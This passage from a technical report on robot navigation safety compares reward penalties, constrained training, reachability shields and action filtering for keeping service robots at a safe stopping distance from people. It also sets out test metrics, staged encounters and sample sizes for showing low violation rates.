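R is the sum of the two radii in metres and v is the relative speed in m/s. If both radii are 0.5 m, the penalty starts at a gap of 0.20 m when the robot and person move together, and at 2.80 m when a robot moving at 1 m/s meets someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The separation formula gave 2.88 m for that meeting, so the penalty starts at almost the right distance. This is partly luck, because with radii of 0.3 m it would start at 1.93 m, even though a smaller robot with the same brakes needs just as much room.

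The zone also narrows at the sides as relative speed rises, from 20 cm to 6 cm in the same meeting. The robot can therefore pass 10 cm from a person at full speed without penalty, which does not protect a hospital patient who steps sideways as the robot draws level.

The researchers trained four learning methods with each penalty in a simulated square with five people, then tested them on 500 cases at each crowd size.

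| Learning method | Penalty | Success, 5 people | Success, 20 people | Mean smallest time to collision, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | Distance | 89% | 32% | 3.60 s |
| CADRL | Relative velocity | 90% | 34% | 4.31 s |
| LSTM-RL | Distance | 99% | 34% | 2.84 s |
| LSTM-RL | Relative velocity | 97% | 42% | 2.74 s |
| SARL | Distance | 98% | 44% | 3.29 s |
| SARL | Relative velocity | 99% | 59% | 3.80 s |
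| SOADRL | Distance | 88% | 34% | 3.64 s |
| SOADRL | Relative velocity | 92% | 25% | 4.32 s |

Relative velocity helped three of the four methods in the densest crowd. The researchers suspect that SOADRL did worse because part of its network handles fixed obstacles, and its training included none. Extra training with obstacles narrowed the difference at 20 people to 40% against 37%, still in favour of the distance penalty. The study doesn't report clearance or separate collisions from timeouts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is in safety.

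Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. *TASC* (Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) penalises a simulated service robot when this time falls below 2.5 s. At a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, the penalty starts at a gap of 6.5 m, well before the robot has to brake. When the robot is level with someone, the gap has stopped closing and this penalty disappears, so TASC covers that case with a separate distance penalty.

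To test whether the time to collision helps, the team trained four policies with it and four without. With ten people in the room, the average rate of collisions with people was 18.4% for the policies that used it and 24.2% for the others. With five people, the rates were 4.7% and 8.6%. All four policies that used it succeeded more often than any of the four that didn't. But the team removed the penalty and the matching sensor input together, so the input may account for most of the improvement.

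None of these penalties depends on how well the robot can brake. A developer could instead penalise the shortfall, which is the distance required at the current speed minus the actual gap. A robot driving at 1 m/s towards a person standing 0.40 m ahead needs 0.80 m, so it is 0.40 m short. At 0.5 m/s it needs 0.275 m and gets no penalty. Slowing down therefore improves the score, which the CALF reward didn't ensure.

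### A budget for closeness

Any penalty still needs a weight, and the effect of a weight is hard to predict. Constrained training lets the developer set a limit on the behaviour instead. The mathematical form is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost C as well as a reward R:

maximise E[ΣR] subject to E[ΣC] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many runs, and d is the budget. Most methods turn this into an ordinary reward by charging a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. After each batch of runs, the training program adjusts the price:

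λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d))

where η sets how fast the price moves. Suppose each margin violation costs 1, the budget is 0.10 violations per run, the price is 2.0 points and η is 5. The latest batch averaged 0.30 violations, so the price rises by 5 × 0.20 to 3.0.

Raising the violation penalty from 2 to 3 can change the policy's decision. With CALF's time penalty, waiting 3 s loses 0.40 points. If driving on adds a 15% chance of a violation, it loses 0.30 points at the old violation penalty and 0.45 at the new one, so the policy now scores better by waiting. If average violations later drop to 0.06, the violation penalty falls to 2.8. The penalty stops changing when the average matches the budget.

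At that final penalty weight, training is the same as with a fixed penalty of that size, but nobody had to guess the size. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated robot that follows one person through a crowd of 40. Doubling the weight on safety barely changed the rate of collisions with people, from 12.88% to 12.80%. Doubling the weight on following left the average following distance at 2.26 m and raised those collisions to 15.44%.

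When the team tightened the safety budget and loosened the following budget, collisions with people fell as intended, from 14.24% to 8.80% of runs, and the robot followed at 2.54 m instead of 2.23 m. However, it lost the person it was following in 10.08% of runs, up from 3.20%. The team changed both budgets together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. A collision in about one run out of eleven is still far too many for a ward. On a real robot, the policy completed seven of ten runs. The researchers attributed the three failures to perception errors and to a person who outpaced the robot.

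Yao and colleagues set the five limits described earlier on intrusions rather than collisions because collisions are too rare to guide training. They draw a circle around each person's current and predicted positions, and enlarge the circles around predicted positions when the predictions have been poor. If the method aims for circles that are too small one time in ten, it widens the circle by 4.5 cm each time the person ends up outside it and shrinks it by 0.5 cm each time they end up inside. These changes balance when the person ends up outside one time in ten.

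The comparison below uses the same network and uncertainty estimates with and without the budget. In the tests, a robot that drives at up to 1 m/s shares a 12 m square with 20 simulated people.

| Measure | Without budget | With budget |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Collisions | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Time spent intruding on people's paths | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Social distance | 0.40 m | 0.44 m |
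| Time to goal | 13.4 s | 17.5 s |
| Collisions when a fifth of people may walk at up to 2 m/s | 23.0% | 12.8% |

The budget halved collisions, but trips took 31% longer. Its main weakness is that it applies only to the crowd used in training. When the crowd included some faster people, the same policy collided more than four times as often (last row).

A very low limit on violations is also hard to enforce. If the limit is one violation in 1,000 encounters, a policy that violates the distance at exactly that rate has no violations in 37% of batches of 1,000 encounters. After each of those batches, training lowers the penalty for violations, although the policy hasn't become any safer. A developer can use larger batches, or limit a more common event, such as coming within twice the required distance.

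### One severe violation or a hundred mild ones

A limit on the average shortfall in distance can allow a dangerous encounter. Suppose two robots drive at 1 m/s towards people standing ahead and need 0.80 m to stop. One keeps enough distance in 99 encounters but comes within 0.10 m of a person at full speed in the hundredth, a shortfall of 0.70 m. The other falls 7 mm short in all 100. Both average a 7 mm shortfall, so they meet the same limit. Counting violations instead would favour the dangerous robot, which has one violation compared with the nearly harmless robot's 100.

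Squaring the shortfall helps, because the dangerous robot's total is then 0.49 and the other's is 0.0049, a hundred times less. The result is still averaged over encounters, so enough good ones can offset a terrible one.

A developer can also limit the average of the worst 1% of encounters, a measure known as conditional value at risk. It is 0.70 m for the dangerous robot and 7 mm for the other, so a limit of 5 cm rules out the first and allows the second. The drawback is that only the worst ten of 1,000 simulated encounters affect the result.

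### Limits at every step

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses reachability, a method from control theory, to estimate the smallest safety margin the robot will have at any later moment if it acts as safely as it can. The usual estimate adds up future violations instead. For a robot that needs 0.80 m to stop from 1 m/s, the margin is 0.70 m when a person is standing 1.50 m ahead. When the person is 0.60 m ahead, the margin is −0.20 m, and no policy can avoid contact.

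The estimate then determines what the policy learns from each step. In states where the robot can still stay safe, training uses only the task reward. In all other states, training ignores the task and pushes the policy towards safer actions. A multiplier instead applies the same penalty weight in every state.

The researchers used this to retrain vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a simulated room with obstacles, a wheeled robot trained this way reached its goal without any violation in 54% of runs, compared with 34% for SafeVLA, an earlier method that uses a multiplier. Its average safety cost was 6.9, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA. When the same safety estimate was applied as an ordinary penalty, the success rate was only 33%, so the switch between the two kinds of training seems to account for most of the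 gain. The paper reports an average reduction in safety cost of 57% across five environments, but the figures in its results table give 47%.

Even the better model failed or broke a safety rule in nearly half its runs, and the obstacles were objects, not people. The safety margin came from a second model that scored camera images for closeness, room to manoeuvre and similar qualities. The margin isn't in metres, so nobody can check it against a stopping distance.

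The method also averages over what people might do, even though it uses the worst moment in each run. Suppose a pass leaves a margin of 0.40 m, except that one time in 1,000 the person steps out and the margin is −0.20 m. The estimate is still almost exactly 0.40 m. To account for the person who steps out, the developer would have to assume that everyone nearby might do so, and the robot would again stop constantly, as it does with the separation formula.

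Retraining these models on real robots is difficult because physical trials are expensive and unsafe exploration has physical consequences, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the trials with a network that predicts video of what would follow each action, and trains the model on safety costs predicted from that video. The predictions will probably leave out human behavior that the video network has never seen.

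### Removing unsafe commands

The strictest option is to leave dangerous commands out of the policy's choices. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy, JESSI, that does this for fixed obstacles. JESSI chooses from a triangle of possible forward speeds and turning rates. Before each choice, the software shrinks the triangle so that the robot's next position cannot overlap anything in the latest laser scan.

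JESSI is also a multi-task network. It learns to estimate people's positions and speeds from laser scans while it learns to drive, and training uses the errors from both tasks to adjust the shared part of the network. The tests covered nine simulated layouts with one to ten people.

| Method | Success | Hit a person | Hit an object | Timeout | Time to goal | Path more than 0.5 m from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
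| JESSI, both tasks trained together | 94.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 18.3 s | 90.1% |
| JESSI, detector fixed beforehand | 95.1% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 18.0 s | 87.9% |
| Plain network with the shrinking triangle | 92.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 17.0 s | 85.0% |
| Plain network | 86.3% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 0.9% | 16.9 s | 87.6% |
| DRA-MPPI, a risk-aware planner | 79.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18.5% | 22.1 s | 93.5% |
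| Dynamic window approach | 67.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 17.8 s | 79.7% |

For the plain network, the shrinking triangle cut collisions with objects from 12.6% to 1.5%, but timeouts rose from 0.9% to 5.4%. It made no difference to collisions with people, which were rare for every method. The people in these tests could see the robot and make room for it, so the low rates of collisions with people may not hold among people who don't make room.

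Training on both tasks together kept the robot more than 0.5 m from people for slightly more of its path. The reward penalises closeness only below 0.2 m, so it didn't directly encourage this extra distance. The study doesn't report the robot's speed at its closest approach, so we can't tell how often it was too close to stop in time.

The triangle also covers only the next 0.25 s step. At 1 m/s the robot travels 0.25 m in that time, but a real robot with the assumed brakes needs 0.80 m to stop. A better rule would exclude any speed from which the robot can't stop within the measured gap. If a person is standing 0.50 m ahead, that rule allows speeds up to 0.74 m/s. A safety filter added after training can apply the same rule, but a policy trained with the rule can learn routes that keep the robot moving.

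### When the robot freezes

A robot that keeps its distance too strictly may stop in a crowd and stay there. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem. They traced it to planners that predict each person's path separately, with less certainty the further ahead they predict.

Suppose two people stand 3 m apart, and a robot 0.5 m wide approaches from 4 m away at 1 m/s. If its planner lets each person's possible position spread by 0.4 m every second, the predicted gap is too narrow after 3.1 s, but the robot needs 4 s to reach it. In a dense crowd this happens to every gap. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person wouldn't solve the problem, because people get through crowds by making room for each other, so the planner has to predict how people will respond to the robot. Van Der Meer and colleagues saw the original problem in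 DRA-MPPI, which timed out when uncertainty about people's positions made every path look dangerous.

Learned policies can freeze because of their rewards. Suppose a trip across a crowded lobby earns 20 points and involves five violations however carefully the robot drives. Once the penalty exceeds 4 points per violation, waiting at the entrance scores higher than crossing, and the policy stays within its violation limit without delivering anything. If people walking up to a stopped robot also count as violations, even waiting exceeds the limit, and the penalty keeps rising. Violations should therefore count only while the robot is moving.

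Strict limits don't always make a robot freeze. Yao and colleagues trained a policy with an intrusion budget, and it timed out in only 0.13% of runs because it learned to go around the crowd. Its paths were about 22% longer.

TASC's reward strongly discourages freezing by deducting 50 points for a timeout, the same as for a collision. Timeouts stayed below 0.5%, but the share of runs that ended in a collision with a person rose from 4.5% with five people to 17.4% with ten. Malmir and colleagues think both results probably come from the same incentives. Six of their eight retrained policies stood still when nobody else was in the room, a fault that would not appear in tests with crowds.

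The team then added a rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision was less than a set time away. With ten people, a threshold of 0.5 s lowered the collision rate slightly, to 16.4%. A threshold of 2.0 s raised it to 30.9% because people walked into the stopped robot. The simulated people steer around the robot but never slow down for it. In the original ten-person tests, the person was also approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions.

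Real people usually do slow down, and the researchers consider a temporary stop the safer failure around them. But a stationary robot is still a hazard to anyone who hasn't noticed it, such as a blind person or someone pushing a bed. If a person walks into it at 1.6 m/s, the impact has less energy than if the robot were also moving toward them at 1 m/s, which would make it 2.6 times as high. Where the robot stops also matters, since it may block a doorway or an escape route.

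The remedies are therefore meant to keep the robot out of places where it would have to stop. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a 2026 survey, describes a method that predicts where the robot is likely to freeze or get in people's way, and adjusts its speed to keep it out of those places. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot picks a group that is going its way and follows it. This works only if there is such a group, and a hospital corridor at night may well not have one. When the Toyota robot moves aside early, it stops in a wide part of the corridor, which doesn't require a group to follow.

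### Asking people which behaviour they prefer

People can often tell which of two robots they prefer, even if they can't put a number on the distance a robot should keep. Dance and Choi (2020) used such preferences to tune a robot that serves drinks in a café. They trained one policy to accept seven settings: four limits on speed and acceleration, the shortest acceptable time to collision, the penalty for going below it, and the penalty for an emergency stop. Changing a setting changes the robot's behaviour immediately, without retraining.

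Five people answered 20 questions each about which of two trips suited the café better. A model gave every combination of settings a score f and estimated the chance that someone would prefer the first of two as

1 / (1 + exp(f₂ − f₁))

The program used the answers to choose the next pairs. People then preferred the final settings to random ones in 28 of 30 comparisons. A score difference of about 2.6 would produce that result.

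This is good evidence that 100 questions can improve on a random choice, but the same five people did the tuning and the judging, and they watched videos instead of standing in front of the robot. A hundred questions are also very unlikely to include a violation that occurs once in 10,000 trips. Preferences measure comfort, and people in the hallway trials were comfortable with far less room than the separation formula requires.

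The speed and acceleration settings were hard limits, so the policy could not exceed them to earn more reward. A safety team can therefore use the stopping tests to set the top speed, rule out any combination of speed and acceleration that fails them, and let people choose among the rest.

### Which method to use

For a small team with one simulator, the shortfall penalty is a sensible start because it needs only measured braking values and little computing time. The TASC policy took about nine hours to train on a single graphics card, so eight runs, enough to train four policies with each of two rewards, would take about three days. The team could then rank the rewards, but would have no guarantee about how often the chosen policy gets too close to people.

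If the hospital can state how much closeness it will accept, setting that amount as a budget is better than choosing a penalty weight. The team needs enough simulated encounters to measure how often the robot gets too close, and simulated people who behave like those on the ward, including some who ignore the robot. The cost should rise steeply as the robot falls further short of the required distance, and the team should limit the worst 1% of costs as well as the average. Gong and colleagues' method uses extra networks to estimate costs only during training, so the robot doesn't need a faster computer.

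A team that has measured its robot's stopping distance on the actual floors can remove speeds that are unsafe when a person is ahead. This takes less simulation than a small budget does, because it doesn't depend on how often people step out, but it works only if the sensors detect them. Where a corridor is too narrow to leave the full distance beside the robot, the team still needs a low speed limit and contact tests.

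For a vision-language-action model, the reachability method has performed better in simulation so far, but its margin should come from measured distances if the robot has a laser scanner. Preference tuning can be the final step with any of these methods, once every option meets the limits.

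## Testing for violations that the success rate hides

Whichever training method a team chooses, its tests need to measure whether the robot drives too close to people or too fast, as well as its success rate.

### Scores to report beside success

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for robot arms, splits the success rate in two. The safe success rate is the share of runs that finish the task without breaking a safety rule, and the unsafe success rate is the share that finish it but break one. For a mobile robot, a run is unsafe if the robot gets too close to a person even once.

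A test report on a service robot should include these scores:

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Safe success rate | Runs that finish with no violation, divided by all runs |
| Unsafe success rate | Runs that finish with at least one violation, divided by all runs |
| Violation rate | Runs with at least one violation, finished or not, divided by all runs |
| Minimum clearance | The smallest gap in each encounter, shown as a distribution |
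| Time below the required distance | Seconds per encounter in which the gap is smaller than the robot needs at its current speed |
| Speed divided by distance | The highest value in each encounter |
| Time to collision | The gap divided by the closing speed, lowest value in each encounter |
| Depth of the worst violation | The largest shortfall divided by the distance required, from 0 (none) to 1 (contact) |

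In the invented example below, policies A and B each make five deliveries past a person standing still in the robot's path. The stopping distances are based on the braking values assumed throughout this report, and the robot's margin for stopping is smallest when it is closest to the person.

| Run | Result for both | Smallest gap for both (m) | A's speed (m/s) | A needs (m) | B's speed (m/s) | B needs (m) |
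|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivered | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 2 | Delivered | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Delivered | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Delivered | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 5 | Timed out | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

Policies A and B differ only in speed. Both succeed in 80% of runs, and the smallest gap averages 0.54 m for both. But A's safe success rate is 0%, while B's is 80%. A's worst violation is in run 3, where its gap is 0.45 m short of the 0.80 m it needs, a depth of 56%.

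Navigation papers often take the smallest distance to a person in each run and average it over all runs. *RANGER* (2026), which covers a policy that steers by camera, does this, as do Vaglio and colleagues. An average can hide the one encounter that matters, as with the two robots that averaged the same 7 mm shortfall, so the lowest value and the first and fifth percentiles are more useful. *RESONATE* (2026), which describes a testbed for physical robots, adds the share of time the robot spends in each of four zones around a person. This shows how long the robot stayed close, but not how fast it was moving.

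No single limit on the ratio of speed to distance suits every speed. With the assumed brakes, the highest ratio at which a robot can still stop for a standing person is 1.82 per second at 0.5 m/s, 1.25 at 1 m/s and 0.77 at 2 m/s. The ratio is also the same whether the robot is driving towards the person or away. Time to collision takes direction into account, but it stops being useful once the robot is alongside someone. Both measures can help explain a violation, but whether one occurred depends on whether the robot was closer than the required distance.

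Distance scores should cover failed runs as well as successful ones. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) calculates them from successful runs only, to separate comfort from the ability to reach the goal. This leaves out every run that ended in a collision. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms and found that 58% of failed runs broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful ones.

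A falling collision rate doesn't guarantee that people get more room. In *Can I join you?*, Zhang, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of humanoid robots that had to make room for another robot in lifts, hallways and crowded rooms. With an older controller, 57% of the recorded frames contained a collision. Their best controller cut this to 0.18%, but the share of frames in which a robot's personal space was too small rose from 22% to 33%. The simulation replayed only one approach path per setting, so the exact figures mean little, but a team that tracked only collisions would have missed the loss of personal space.

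### Robots that look safe because they hardly move

A robot can have a low violation rate because it does very little. The rate is zero if the robot never leaves its charging bay, and nearly zero if it sets out but freezes at the first doorway.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a run "engaged" if the robot arm touches an object that matters to the task, and "vacuous-safe" if it never does. The overall violation rate is the share of runs that are engaged multiplied by the violation rate among those runs.

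Suppose robots C and D each make 100 runs. C meets people in 10 runs and commits a violation in five of them, while D meets people in 90 runs and commits a violation in nine of them. C has a lower overall violation rate than D, 5% compared with 9%, but in the runs where the robots meet people, C's rate is 50% and D's is 10%.

For a mobile robot, an encounter could start when the robot is driving and a person comes within 3 m. The robot then gets credit for stopping correctly, but not for spending the day parked. The report should give the number of encounters and deliveries alongside the violation rate.

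### Passing a baby and passing a box

A household robot should pass a crawling baby more slowly, and at a greater distance, than a cardboard box. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots controlled by large pretrained models do this. Its benchmark, OSMA-Bench, contains 625 simulated kitchen scenes built from five layouts, seven routes and 18 obstacles. Six obstacles are living, such as a baby or a dog, six are fragile, such as a vase, and six are robust, such as a rubbish bin. The scenes come in matched sets in which only the obstacle changes, and none of the obstacles moves.

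The researchers tested three ways of turning a model's output into motion. Vision-language-action models send movement commands directly. Waypoint models choose the robot's next destination from numbered points on an image. Code-writing models produce a short program that sets the clearance and speed for each obstacle, and a conventional planner then finds the path.

| Type of control | Reached the goal | Successes without a collision | Caution score | Mean speed at first contact (m/s) |
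|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action, 4 models | 28.1–69.2% | 40.6–57.8% | −0.60 to −0.26 | 0.43–0.48 |
| Waypoint, 8 models | 47.8–96.2% | 77.8–89.5% | −0.14 to 0.13 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Code-writing, 8 models | 52.5–99.7% | 94.9–99.5% | 0.17 to 0.49 | 0.42–0.68 |

Even the best vision-language-action model hit the obstacle in 42% of the runs that counted as successes. The code-writing models did far better, but they also received a view from above and a description of the objects in the scene, while the vision-language-action models had only the robot's own cameras. A robot in a hospital corridor would rarely have a view from above.

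The caution score (the Semantic Sensitivity Index) measures whether a robot is most careful near living things, less careful near fragile objects and least careful near robust ones. It compares the three groups on seven measures: the smallest clearance, and the mean and peak of speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), each divided by distance. A score of 1 means the expected order every time, 0 means no consistent order, and −1 means the reverse order every time. Ignoring ties, the code-writing models' scores of 0.17 to 0.49 mean that about 58% to 75% of the comparisons came out in the expected order, compared with 50% by chance.

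The negative scores of the vision-language-action models are weaker evidence than they look, because the score uses only scenes that all four models completed without a collision, which left six of the 35 matched sets.

The code-writing models left 16 to 25 cm more room around fragile objects than around robust ones, but 4 to 11 cm less around living things than around fragile objects. Size may explain some of the smaller clearance around living things, since a person takes up more of a narrow passage than a vase does. The models' collisions were rare but could be serious. Qwen3.5-4B, which had the best collision-free share, stayed in contact for 14 s on average when it touched something.

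### A speed limit that never took effect

A robot that has to pass close to a child can at least slow down. Bae and colleagues looked at the programs written by one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find out why the robot didn't.

The model could rank obstacles by how much care they needed. When the researchers asked it only for a clearance and a speed, its answers followed the expected order almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98. The score for the same two values fell to 0.45 when the model also had to write the whole program.

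Asking for the values separately restored their order but barely changed the robot's motion, because the speed limits never took effect. In one of the team's examples, the program sets a minimum distance of 50 cm from a crawling baby and limits the robot to 40% of normal speed within 30 cm of the baby. The planner keeps the robot at least 50 cm away, so the speed limit never applies. The same thing happened in every scene with this model.

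| How the model set the values | Order of the values | Order in the motion | Collision-free success | Scenes where the speed limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values alone, no program | 0.98 | – | – | – |
| Values and program together | 0.45 | 0.38 | 98.6% | 0% |
| The same, with two safety prompts | 0.57 | 0.51 | 98.2% | 0% |
| Values in a separate question | 0.97 | 0.39 | 100% | 0% |
| Clearance first, then speed and its zone | 0.93 | 0.58 | 95.7% | 59% |

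To fix this, the model chose the clearance first and then a slow zone that extended beyond it. This improved the order in the motion, but the robot failed more often. Only testing in a second kitchen, with the same geometry but different decoration, showed that this version could complete without a collision 24 scenes that it had failed in the main test. All 24 involved a living obstacle, and in 15 of them the robot had run out of time in the main test without touching anything.

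The original programs had a sensible speed limit next to the word "baby", so someone reading them could have assumed the limit worked. A test therefore has to record whether each limit changed the robot's speed, which takes only one extra column in the log.

Telling the robots to be careful didn't help much. For the code-writing model, safety prompts slightly improved the order of caution but did not increase collision-free success. One vision-language-action model succeeded without a collision in 38.7% of scenes with the plain instruction, 35.7% with the obstacle named and "Be very careful" added, and 34.7% with an instruction to slow down and keep its distance. These drops are small enough to be partly chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

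A second model that chose the safest of four possible movements raised collision-free success from 37.9% to 44.6%, but it made the order of caution worse. It also saw images of what each movement would actually lead to, an advantage no real robot has.

The benchmark also can't detect slow reactions, because its obstacles stay still. The four vision-language-action models carried out 0.8 to 2.5 s of movement before they processed new images. At 1 m/s, a robot that processes new images every 2.5 s can travel 2.5 m before it responds to someone who has just stepped into its path. The study covered only small open models, with at most 35 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

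### Unsafe successes among robot arms

The gap between success and safety also appears in tests of robot arms, where researchers have compared far more policies. Fan and colleagues scored 24 vision-language-action policies on existing simulated tasks, without changing the tasks or retraining the policies. Their rules cover contact force, objects knocked out of place, tilted loads, slipping grips, motor load and collisions of the arm with itself.

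A high success rate can hide many violations. On tabletop tasks, 15 policies had success rates above 90%, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one rule. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one. The scenes contain no people, so these figures don't measure how often a robot comes too close to someone.

More successful policies weren't necessarily safer. Among five policies tested on the same kitchen runs, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of runs without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The most successful policy therefore also had the most runs that succeeded despite a violation, 37.7% of all its runs.

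The researchers also measure the depth of the worst violation in each run. With a force limit of 200 N, a contact of 201 N and a contact of 500 N each count as one violation. The depth score divides the excess force by a fixed scale, also 200 N in this example, and caps the result at 1, so the two contacts score 0.005 and 1. One kitchen policy had the fewest unsafe successes but the deepest violations on average. The depth score proposed above for distances works the same way, with contact as the worst case.

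An evaluator should also log every control step, because some violations are brief. In runs that exceeded a force limit, the excess typically lasted only one to four control steps, while a displaced object stayed displaced for dozens. A distance violation can be just as brief when a robot passes someone at speed.

These scores can also improve a policy. Fan and colleagues made 607 pairs of successful runs, each with one safe run and one unsafe run, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. On 200 new test runs, the share without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training attempts, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success rate could not have been used to choose the preferred run, because both runs in each pair had succeeded.

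### Who avoided the collision

A robot can avoid collisions because people move out of its way. The policies described earlier, which were trained among cooperative people, relied on this until they met people who didn't move. *Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) proposes a score that divides the credit for an avoided collision between the robot and the person.

The calculation starts from how closely the two would pass if both kept their current speed and direction. If s is the person's position relative to the robot and v is their relative velocity, that predicted distance between centres is

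p = |s × v| / |v|

The conflict between them is then

c = max(0, 1 − p/(R₁ + R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are their radii. It is 1 on a direct collision course and 0 if they would just miss each other. At each step, the method compares the conflict with what it would have been if one of them had not changed speed or direction. The difference is that party's contribution.

Suppose both radii are 0.5 m and the predicted distance is 0.2 m, so the conflict is 0.8. The robot steers until the predicted distance is 0.7 m, which lowers the conflict to 0.3. The person then steps aside and removes the rest. Ignoring the weighting for time, the robot gets 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the responsibility and the person gets 37.5%. If neither had changed course, they would have collided, and the method would have assigned the whole conflict to "time".

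In a simulated 10 m square with 20 people, a robot that ignored everyone had zero responsibility for avoidance, and people did nearly all the avoiding. The robot's median share of responsibility was 3% with a planner that could see only 1 m ahead, and 33% when it steered by the same rules as the people.

A companion score, engagement, shows who made a conflict worse. When a simulated robot drove between two people walking together, it avoided the first by turning towards the second, and it caused 56% of the conflict with the second. When it went around both, on the side where it met only one of them, it caused none of the conflict.

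The robot should get close to 100% of the credit for avoiding a collision when it overtakes someone from behind, because that person can't be expected to help. An even split is reasonable when two parties meet head-on. A robot can have a high share and still pass too close. With the radii set to 0.5 m, a robot that overtook a person got full credit for avoiding a collision. When the radii were doubled to include personal space, its share fell to 64%, and nobody resolved the other 36% of the conflict.

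One weakness of the method is that it gives less weight to the kind of early manoeuvre people liked in the Toyota trials. Over a window of 12 s, changes count for more the closer they are to the moment of passing. If a robot moving at 0.4 m/s turns aside when a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s is 8 m away, they are 4 s from meeting and the weight is 0.67. A dodge half a second before they meet has a weight of 0.96. The method also treats every turn as a response to the other party, so it suits open spaces better than winding corridors. Probst and colleagues have tested it only in simulation and plan to compare it with recordings of people. Until then, it is best used to compare two policies in the same scenario.

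### Encounters to stage

Ordinary deliveries contain few difficult encounters, so a test team has to stage them. The plan below is for the corridor robot with a top speed of 1 m/s and the assumed brakes.

| Scenario | Set-up | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Blind corner | A dummy comes into view 1.0 m ahead, moving at 1.6 m/s | Approach the corner at no more than 0.26 m/s and stand still before contact |
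| Overtaking | A dummy moves ahead at 0.5 m/s and shifts sideways as the robot draws level | Stay behind, or pass at a speed that contact tests have shown to be harmless |
| Sudden stop | A dummy moves ahead at 1 m/s and stops dead | Follow at least 0.80 m behind and stop without contact |
| Child | A dummy about 1 m tall runs towards the robot at 3 m/s from 5 m away | Stand still before contact |
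| Group | Two dummies face each other 1.5 m apart, and one moves back 0.5 m | Go around the pair and keep the required distance after the move |

The team should vary the lighting, clothing, load and floor in each scenario, and repeat some scenarios with a wheelchair or a walking frame. *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of robots that learn from human driving, combined different paths and crowds into 27 simulated scenarios, with one aggressive pedestrian for every two regular ones. A similar mix would suit a ward, where some people hurry and others don't look up.

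Sudden stops by pedestrians are especially worth testing. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) examined what simulated robots do when a pedestrian pauses. Human operators waited correctly 81.8% of the time, while the models tended to give up on their target or keep driving into the person's space.

Tests should use dummies before volunteers. A soft dummy on a rail can enter the robot's path at the same speed and moment in every run, and a failed test injures nobody. Because the dummy never steps aside, it represents a person who hasn't noticed the robot. The team can start the robot at a speed that contact tests have shown to be safe, then raise it in steps.

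Volunteers should take part only in scenarios where the dummy tests produced no violation, and an operator should hold a stop button. Tests with volunteers can show whether people hesitate, change direction or misunderstand the robot, which tests with a dummy can't. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey, notes that pedestrians may negotiate with a robot or block it on purpose, and that laboratory studies can't fully reproduce this behavior. Testers should therefore ask some volunteers to get in the robot's way. They should always use a dummy for the running child.

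### How many encounters are enough

If a robot has a true violation rate of p, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the results for 20 and 50 trials. The last column is based on an assumed two minutes to set up and run each physical encounter.

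| Encounters without a violation | The true rate could still be as high as | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |

A robot that meets 200 people a day and commits a violation in 1% of those encounters commits two a day. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it commits one about every 50 days. A team would need about six months of full-time work to show the lower rate by physical testing alone.

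To show a violation rate below 1%, the team needs about 300 encounters with no violations, about 475 with one, or about 630 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of calculation to learned policies, points out that the number grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit. If a robot's true rate is 0.9%, the team may need many thousands of encounters to show that it is below 1%.

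The team also has to set the number of encounters in advance. If it keeps adding encounters until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Sequential tests, which have planned stopping rules, avoid this problem and can save time.

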